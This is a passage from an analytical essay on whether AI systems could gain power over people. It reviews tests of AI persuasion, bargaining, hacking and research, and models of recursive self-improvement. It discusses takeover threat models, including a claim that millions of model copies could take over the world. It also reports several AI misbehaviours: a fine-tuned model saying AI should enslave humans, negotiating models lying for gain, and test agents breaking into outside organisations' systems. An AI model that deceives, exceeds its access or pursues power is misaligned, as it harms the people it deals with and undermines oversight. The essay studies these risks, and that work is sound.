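The lack of an entry for economic productivity is more serious, because AI systems may gain control through it with everyone's agreement. Developers sell productivity, so they are unlikely to treat it as a danger sign. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes how businesses could have an economic incentive to turn decisions over to AI systems. Those systems would then make up a growing part of the economy, which would strengthen the incentive.

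Evaluators and developers disagree most visibly about persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, but dropped it in April 2025. The revised framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including investigating misuse and limiting the use of its products for political campaigning. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and AI research, but not for persuasion, which Anthropic considered not yet well enough understood. Google DeepMind, however, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

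According to *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), the code of practice for the EU's AI Act names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code doesn't specify which abilities lead to each risk, so *Bench-2-CoP* supplies its own mapping, which traces loss of control to abilities including self-replication, self-improvement and AI research.

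OpenAI's approach suits mass propaganda, which takes many messages and leaves traces that investigators can find. It is much less suited to Sotala's case, in which an AI system talks one senior official into a disastrous decision. That may take only a few conversations, and the official may have acted before anyone investigates.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines dangerous capabilities with a list that includes eight of the nine abilities from 2023, among them persuasion and political strategy. It leaves out long-horizon planning, perhaps because planning isn't harmful in itself and useful AI systems need it. But a system that can't plan is unlikely to combine the other eight abilities into a bid for power, so planning deserves at least as much attention as any of them.

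### What the lists leave out

Bostrom attributes human dominance to the ability to pass on culture, but he does not list that ability separately among the six. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* collected rival theories about what it consists of: handling symbols, processing nested structures such as those in grammar, or sharing goals with other people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that cognitive abilities give humans power collectively, together with the culture and technology they inherit.

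AI systems might be unusually good at passing on knowledge. If 1,000 copies of a system each spend a day on a different problem and then share everything they learned, each copy ends up with the results of 1,000 days' work instead of one. By most measures of individual intelligence, the copies are equally intelligent whether or not they can share.

Coordination is also missing, though the 2026 list includes collusion between AI systems. Bostrom describes why coordination is hard for people who want to seize power. In a conspiracy of 100, a group of 60 might be able to take over and exclude the other 40. But then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join. A single agent doesn't have this problem, and copies that share a goal might not either.

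Power also depends on traits that aren't cognitive, such as ambition. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have been in a position to impose a world government. It didn't try to do so by force. The attempt would have killed an appalling number of people, and states seldom risk everything they have for a chance of much more. A more ambitious state with the same weapons and no greater intelligence might have tried.

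Willingness to take risks can make intelligence look more important than it is. Suppose 1,000 agents each make ten bets in a row, staking everything they own each time, with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it all. About six will win every bet and end up with 1,024 times what they started with, while the rest will have nothing. An observer who studied only the six might credit their success to better judgment, although all 1,000 made the same choices. More cautious agents would seldom go broke, but few would be as rich as the six.

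Legitimacy, which Patel considers a main source of power, isn't a cognitive ability either. As Sotala points out, whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence. Guards would arrest a far more intelligent person who entered the command room without that authority.

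## What tests of AI systems show about these abilities

Researchers have tested AI systems on most of the abilities in Bostrom's list, often against people. A test is stronger evidence about a struggle for resources the more closely it resembles one. The two sides may have had unequal time, money or information. They may have been scored separately instead of competing directly. And the winner may have gained nothing it could keep and use.

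### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell people which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

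The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
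| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved so little that the change could be due to chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect clearly above the AI's.

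The two sides didn't have equal resources, though. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

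At equal speed, then, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and it won because it could write more. Whether this makes it more intelligent depends on whether speed counts as part of the agent or as a resource, as with the analysts Birch could hire. A debater can't buy the ability to type faster, but a campaign office could have its staff paste in prepared answers, which the experiment didn't allow, or use its own AI system.

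Each listener also heard from only one persuader, whereas voters in an election hear from both sides. The experiments therefore can't show whether a human opponent would be more likely to expose the AI's weaker claims or to run out of time before answering them all.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

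In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by 7 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £23 per conversation. The stakes were too small to show whether anyone would hand over something important. When people got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

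These results bear only indirectly on Sotala's worry about an AI system that manipulates a few powerful officials. The people in the experiments were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among those who already knew more about the issue. An official usually knows the subject and can ask advisers. But even though the effect fades within months, an official could sign an irreversible order before then.

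### Bargaining

Bargaining over a price is a direct, zero-sum contest. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each agent had $100 to spend. It interviewed its owner for less than ten minutes, then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the owner again.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. This let the researchers compare how the same item sold with different agents. For example, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

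On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12 or 13% of the price to either side. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as Opus users rated theirs. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. This can make an advantage last longer, because a competitor who doesn't know he is losing has little reason to rent a better AI system.

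This is one of the fairest comparisons available, since both models had the same money and represented the same people. But real exchanges followed only from the version of the market in which everyone had Opus, so nobody actually lost anything by having Haiku. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, and some had asked their agents to be nice.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property in a simulation. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both buyer and seller, the average price was 7 to 14% lower when a weaker model sold and 1 to 2% higher when a weaker model bought.

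A 14% cut in price can cut profit by a much larger percentage. If a dealer pays $17,000 for a car and normally sells it for $20,000, a 14% lower price reduces the profit from $3,000 to $200. The percentages are a rough guide because they come from 39 cases with an average price of over $1 million, so they mostly reflect expensive property.

OpenAI's o3 was the best at holding out for a good price, but it closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit, about 13 times that of GPT-3.5, by combining good prices with more sales.

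A larger budget could even be a disadvantage. Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and some told the seller their budget and ended up paying more than the retail price. Part of the difference in discounts is automatic, because a buyer with little money can accept only a low price. But no buyer has to pay more than the retail price, so in those cases the larger budget helped the seller.

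A different team tested a model against people. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had students at the end of a business-school negotiation course bargain with GPT-5. They scored each side by its share of the "pie", the total amount by which a deal beats walking away:

share = own gain over walking away ÷ both sides' gains combined

Suppose a seller has an offer of $400,000 for a building, and the buyer could get a similar building for $500,000. The pie is the $100,000 difference. If they agree on $440,000, the buyer gains $60,000, or 60% of the pie.

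In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% on average. The students were always the sellers, so their role may explain some of the gap. In 40 negotiations over a job's pay and several other terms, the researchers assigned the roles at random and coached the students just beforehand. The students took 53.8%, a lead small enough to be due to chance. A stronger model may have a clear advantage over people in one kind of bargaining and none in a closely related kind.

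The team also had 13 models bargain with each other. Models that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share, and models that another AI system rated as having a better reputation took a slightly smaller one. A lie that works has no downside in a single negotiation, but a company that deals with the same suppliers every year might lose more from a bad reputation than it gains from each lie.

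Some models were better than people at finding deals that suit both sides. In another job negotiation, pairs of students achieved 87% of the highest possible combined value, compared with 96% for two copies of GPT-5 and 80% for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. This is some evidence about coordination, which Bostrom's list leaves out, although each copy was bargaining for its own side.

A generally stronger model doesn't always take a larger share of the profits in a negotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between buyers and suppliers. In one version with large profits to divide, GPT-5.2 as the buyer left the seller with a gain of $2,823, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini left $1,699. GPT-4o-mini bargained more aggressively and did well when it reached a deal, but it reached deals less reliably.

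*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that information had the opposite effect from the one game theory predicts. When only the buyer or only the seller had the relevant information, the other got most of the gains from the deal. This happened with all five models, and the effect was weakest in the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

This may be because developers train these models to be honest and helpful, which is a disadvantage in a bluffing game. If so, the results reflect a model's tendency to take advantage of others as well as its ability to do so. A developer could change the tendency without improving the ability, so a model's generosity in these tests is weak evidence of what a differently trained version would do.

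### Strategy

One of the best tests of AI strategy against people took place in 2022, when Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online league for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. Over 40 games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and placed in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

This was a real contest because the seven sides start with nearly equal forces and nobody can win without allies, so Cicero needed people to cooperate with it. But the players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Leela's results suggest that longer games would have helped the humans. The rules also limited what anyone could do, so a losing player couldn't bring in an eighth country or appeal to a court.

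Tests that simulate a business last longer but often include no human rivals. In 2025 the company Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending-machine business, starting with $500. The best model ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it ended with $844. In some runs the same model misunderstood a routine event, such as a delivery date, and the business failed, with no competitor there to take its customers.

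Forecasting tournaments compare AI systems with many people on real events. In the summer of 2025, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth among hundreds of entrants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Good forecasts help with planning, but the entrants can't influence the events, and nobody is trying to mislead them. In simulated international crises, researchers often have AI models play both sides. Those games can rank the models against each other, but they can't show how a model would do against a government.

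Winning a long contest also depends on learning from defeats. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had several leading models play a complex board game 30 times, with a notepad to record lessons. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve. That would be a serious weakness against an opponent who adapts, as the Go attacks showed.

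### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI agents on simulated attacks against company networks. One attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. Stronger models have come out since.

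These completion rates come from a simulated network with no security staff to notice the intruder and shut it out, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An attacker may also gain nothing from completing 22 of 32 steps if the data or money is behind the last one. On the other hand, an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A defender who learns from the first failed attempt would lower that figure.

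In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test got into the systems of outside organisations, so real networks don't always stop them.

### Research

AI agents already beat human experts at some research tasks where the goal is to improve a number, such as making a small language model train faster. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could also do research that includes deciding what would count as a good answer. They used the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data has changed in ways that make a model's predictions unreliable.

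For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further money for computing, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's two papers as if reviewing them for the conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired computers that kept crashing. Their first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' early approaches, but they abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on one method after five. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It still had 110 hours before its deadline, but it wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work.

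The agents also did not make good use of criticism. Each could ask other AI systems to review its drafts. Many of the reviews pointed out the flaws that the human experts later objected to, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

More resources would probably not have helped much, since both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it instead spent all the money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had too little for its most promising idea. In Hanson's terms, these agents' output depended less on the size of their inputs than on how badly they managed them.

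The study doesn't show that people would have done better with the same resources, because no human team got six days and $3,000 to answer the same questions. The original authors had worked for months and used far more computing power. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way.

The researchers point out that some of them, including Kapoor and Narayanan (who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*), are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Their choice of questions could reflect those doubts. They also studied only two papers, and couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's ability to do AI research.

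How much these failures matter for intelligence amplification depends on what progress in AI requires. Agents with these weaknesses could still speed it up a great deal if most of it comes from improving a number that a computer can check. But if progress depends on recognising that a whole approach has failed, they would need people to do that for them.

### Earning

The best evidence on earning comes from real work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, where programmers store their code, comparing those who started using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The total increase rose to 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer, and to 180% with agents that work on their own.

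The number of finished products released rose much less, by about 30%, according to a summary by Robeco in the investment newsletter *Code vs. ship*. Software also needs people to decide what to build, check that it works and approve it, and those people hadn't become 180% faster.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra AI effort is useless without extra human effort, like left shoes without right ones. At very high values, either can do the other's job. A simple production function with an elasticity of 0.25 is

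output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the work that AI speeds up, *H* is the work that only people do, and the two count equally. That equal weighting is an assumption made to keep the example simple.

| AI-assisted work (*A*) | Human work (*H*) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 (up 180%) | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

Once *A* has risen by 180%, raising it further, even without limit, would add only two percentage points. Doubling the human work would add far more. In these conditions, an AI system would produce little more by working faster. To produce much more, it would have to learn the jobs that people still do or get more people to do them.

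The extra software didn't bring developers more users overall either. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't. Developers compete for people's time, and a tool available to all developers doesn't give people more time. The study measures how AI affected its users' output, not whether a developer with AI takes customers from one without it. Any money the software earned went to the developers and their employers.

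There is less evidence on whether AI systems can earn money on their own. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI reported a test of AI agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, design and video. The best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so this figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now. The test also left out much of what freelancers do to earn a living, such as finding clients, agreeing on a price and getting paid.

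### What remains unmeasured

Most of these tests measure one ability at a time, but taking resources from a determined competitor would require several. Suppose a plan has five steps, including earning money, renting computers and persuading a supplier, and an agent has an 80% chance of success at each. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the agent notices each failure and can try once more, its chance at each step rises to 96%, and the plan succeeds about 82% of the time.

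The ability to recover from failure can therefore matter more than a better score at any single step. The research agents were bad at this, since they kept using approaches that had failed. But the calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A supplier who has caught an agent lying will be harder to persuade the next day, and he may warn others. To measure this, a test would need people who remember what the agent did and can act on it.

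The human side was also weaker in these tests than it would be in a real struggle. The debaters and students worked alone and without AI. No test put an AI system against a company with lawyers, security staff, money and its own AI systems. In Ngo's terms, most of the results concern one person with minutes or hours to respond, while the argument about taking control concerns large groups with months or years.

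The winners rarely gained anything they could use in the next contest. In a real economy, an agent could spend its profits on computing power or staff, so even a small advantage in bargaining could add up. But each test began from the same starting position, so the tests can't show whether AI systems would build on their gains or waste them, as some of the simulated shopkeepers did.

The agents were also trying to do what the researchers had asked. Such a test can show that a system can persuade someone or break into a network, but not whether it would realize on its own that doing so would help it, or whether it would want to. Researchers could learn more by giving an agent money, plenty of time and real rivals, and letting it choose its own methods. But an agent that succeeded in a more realistic test could also do more harm.

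## How these abilities arise in AI systems

Language models learn to haggle over a bike or argue with a debating champion through training, not from instructions written by programmers. How they learn these abilities affects which others are likely to develop alongside them, how fast the abilities may grow, and whether competitors can acquire them too.

### Many abilities from one kind of training

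A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, it reads a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then shifts the numbers slightly, so that the word that really came next would have had a higher probability. It tries to reduce this penalty:

penalty in bits = log₂(1 ÷ probability given to the actual next word)

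A model that gives the actual word a probability of 1/8 has a penalty of 3 bits, and one that gives it 1/2 has a penalty of 1 bit.

Predicting varied text takes varied abilities. Being able to add helps a model predict the last line of a worked sum, and understanding what a suspect is hiding helps it predict what he will say next in an interrogation. But the model uses the same parameters for every passage, so training favors abilities that help with many kinds of text. A change that helps only with cricket reports hardly lowers the total prediction error, while one that helps the model keep track of who knows what reduces errors on novels, court transcripts and emails. Developers later train the model on many kinds of tasks, which again favors broadly useful abilities.

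If this account is right, models that are good at one thing should tend to be good at others. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this on dozens of models using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance between models, then further sums that capture what is left. The first sum captured about 80% of the variance.

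Later work with a wider range of tests found a weaker but still strong correlation. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component explained about half the variance in benchmark scores.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet tend to spell better because they are older, but among ten-year-olds the correlation almost disappears. Similarly, a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, but two models from 2026 may each be better at different things.

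Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one.

Even a single strong factor behind models' test scores would not rule out gaps in their abilities. Psychologists call the human version of this factor *g*, and Krakauer (2026) stresses in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. Models could rank in the same order on every test and still all fail one that a child would pass. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models, so a single scale of difficulty doesn't fit both. A human competing against a model would look for tasks like these.

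Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a developer in the deep world might produce a master manipulator by accident, while one in the contingent world would have to do so deliberately.

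Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world, in which a model's abilities depend on what its developer chose to invest in, in the second-largest component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, but relatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and without extra investment its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, though, and a developer with enough money can train its models for all of these abilities.

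### Whether training on code brings power

Patel claims that skills such as coding are only weakly tied to power. This claim is least convincing for hacking and AI research, two of the abilities on Bostrom's list. Finding a security flaw is mostly a matter of reading code closely. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

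Training on code also has some effect outside programming. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, compared fairly small models trained with and without code. Training on code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%. It improved coding twelvefold, so nearly all the benefit was in coding.

Training can also change a model's inclinations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user wasn't told about. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Training on ordinary code doesn't have this effect, but the result is relevant to Patel's argument, which concerns drives as well as skills, because narrow training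 on code changed what looked like the model's drives.

Patel's argument is stronger for persuasion, bargaining and political judgment. If a focus on coding didn't make Claude exceptional at mathematics, which is close to coding, it probably did less for diplomacy. A good test would be to train one of two identical models further on code, then have both bargain with the same people. Patel's point about authority holds whatever the result, because better programming doesn't in itself give a model an office or a reputation, although it does attract customers, whose payments the model's owner can spend on lobbyists.

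### Training for one ability

Developers can train a model for a particular ability directly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method raised a model's score on a hard mathematics contest from about 16% to 71%. The grader checked only the form of the response and whether the final answer was right.

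Persuasion also improves with direct training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate.

It is unclear how much of this is new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning. The models that had gone through reinforcement learning did better with one try at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many tries.

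An example shows how both can be true. Suppose an original model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any try. Training raises the chance to 90% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. With one try per problem, the original model solves 0.5 problems on average and the trained one solves 6.3. With 100 tries, the original solves 9.9 and the trained one solves 7. The trained model would win most contests, because most, like a negotiation, don't allow 100 tries at the same problem. But training would have narrowed the range of problems it can solve while making it more reliable.

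Long tasks are harder to train on. A model that attempts day-long tasks gets one pass-or-fail grade a day, whereas five-minute tasks would give it 288. A failing grade also doesn't show which of a thousand decisions caused the failure. Some jobs have no usable grader because the results take too long to arrive. It could take ten years, for example, to find out whether an alliance was wise. This may be why the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at running experiments but bad at judging their own ideas, since a computer can check whether a program runs more easily than whether an approach is worth another week of work.

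In self-play, an agent plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does and never becomes too easy to beat. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that started with only the rules of Go. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

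KataGo also learned through self-play and still had a weakness that its copies never exploited. Self-play has another problem in games that require allies, because an agent that practises only with its copies may not learn how to deal with other players. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a version of Diplomacy without conversation, using no human games. Its style was incompatible with that of agents trained on human play. They concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman play at Diplomacy.

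### AI systems that improve AI systems

An AI system that is good enough at AI research might not need anyone to train it in diplomacy, since, as Bostrom argues, it could build the skills it lacks. How far this goes depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Suppose each gain causes a further gain *k* times as large. If *k* is below 1, a first gain *g* eventually adds up to

*g* + *kg* + *k*²*g* + … = *g* ÷ (1 − *k*)

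For a first gain of 10%, ignoring compound growth, the totals are:

| *k* | After five gains | In the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 20% |
| 0.98 | 48% | 500% |
| 1 | 50% | No limit |
| 1.02 | 52% | No limit |

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, in which each fission led on average to 1.0006 further fissions. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. The table also shows how hard it is to tell from early progress whether a process is above or below this threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar number, which compares the feedback with the growing difficulty of further progress. By that analysis, AI research could pass the threshold before anyone sees it speed up, and it could also speed up for other reasons without passing it.

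Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate. They measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. In their model, *k* is the product of three factors:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster
- how much a more capable model adds to research effort
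- how much better algorithms add to a model's capability

They put the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They put the third at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point on the index is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, *k* exceeds 1 if one more point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

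Cunningham and colleagues had only weak evidence for the second factor. Anthropic's staff had reported being four times as productive with Claude, after the company's models had gained about 16 points. That works out at 9% per point and makes *k* a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that each point is worth more than it used to be.

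Anthropic rates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

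An AI's share of research work doesn't measure how much it speeds up the research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude could help more by speeding up the work it shares with people, and Anthropic says Claude leads or collaborates on over 90% of the company's research and development.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, the threshold at which it had promised stronger security and monitoring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold with its July models. 80,000 Hours reports that METR calculated a speedup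 factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data, and that Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about that.

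Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord argues from the public scores that Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which tends to bring a one-off jump, and that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after accounting for this. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump might explain the public models but not the later internal ones. The public scores also cover only work that is easy to grade.

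The pace can double while *k* is still below 1. If other sources, such as hiring and new computers, keep producing gains at a steady rate, feedback multiplies that rate by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). A *k* of 0.5 would therefore double the pace, which would then level off. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a *k* close to this, but it may not stay there. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. If such reports measured research effort accurately, and the internal model is less than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5 on the index, *k* would now be above 1. But the reports probably aren't accurate measures of research effort, because people tend to overrate their gains and research also uses computing power, which engineers can't produce just by working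 faster.

Another doubt matters more for Bostrom's argument. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones needed in most of the economy. Only the narrow ones contribute to the feedback, so AI systems might keep getting better at tasks that a computer can check, while their judgment and vision improve slowly because data for those is scarce.

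Feedback can also stall when AI improves only some of the processes involved in training a model, because the others soon account for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They can end without warning, but can resume if AI learns to improve the remaining processes.

### Speed and copies

An AI system can outdo people without being better at any single act of thinking. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He thinks any of them could eventually build the others.

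*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists further advantages of minds that run on computers. Such a mind can copy itself, pass a skill to another mind without years of teaching, and work with copies that share its goals. It takes about twenty years to produce a human expert, who may not share the goals of the people who trained her.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* combines these advantages in a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each copy would take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times, a 40-hour working week takes 48 minutes. The copies could work separately or together, and developers could train groups of them for different jobs. Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance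 of taking over the world if it chose to.

Whether copies make an agent more intelligent or only richer depends partly on what one holds fixed. The computer chips are a resource, and if the owner switches off half of them, half the copies stop and the rest think as well as before. But how much an agent can do with a given number of chips is a property of the agent. A law firm of 50 people that inherits a warehouse full of chips gains no extra workers unless it also has an AI system to run on them. With such a system, its disadvantage against an agent that can run copies of itself may vanish.

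Speed is also a mixed case. The AI persuaders lost their lead over coached debaters when the AIs were limited to human pace, but nobody would slow them down in an actual campaign.

Copies of an AI system are less useful than the same number of different people when the copies all make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 judges each have a 60% chance of deciding a case correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the judges are identical copies that read the same file and always agree, the majority is right 60% of the time. A competitor who finds a weakness in one copy, like KataGo's blind spot, has found it in all of them. Training groups of copies differently would help, though it would also make them more likely to disagree.

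### Whether one system would pull ahead

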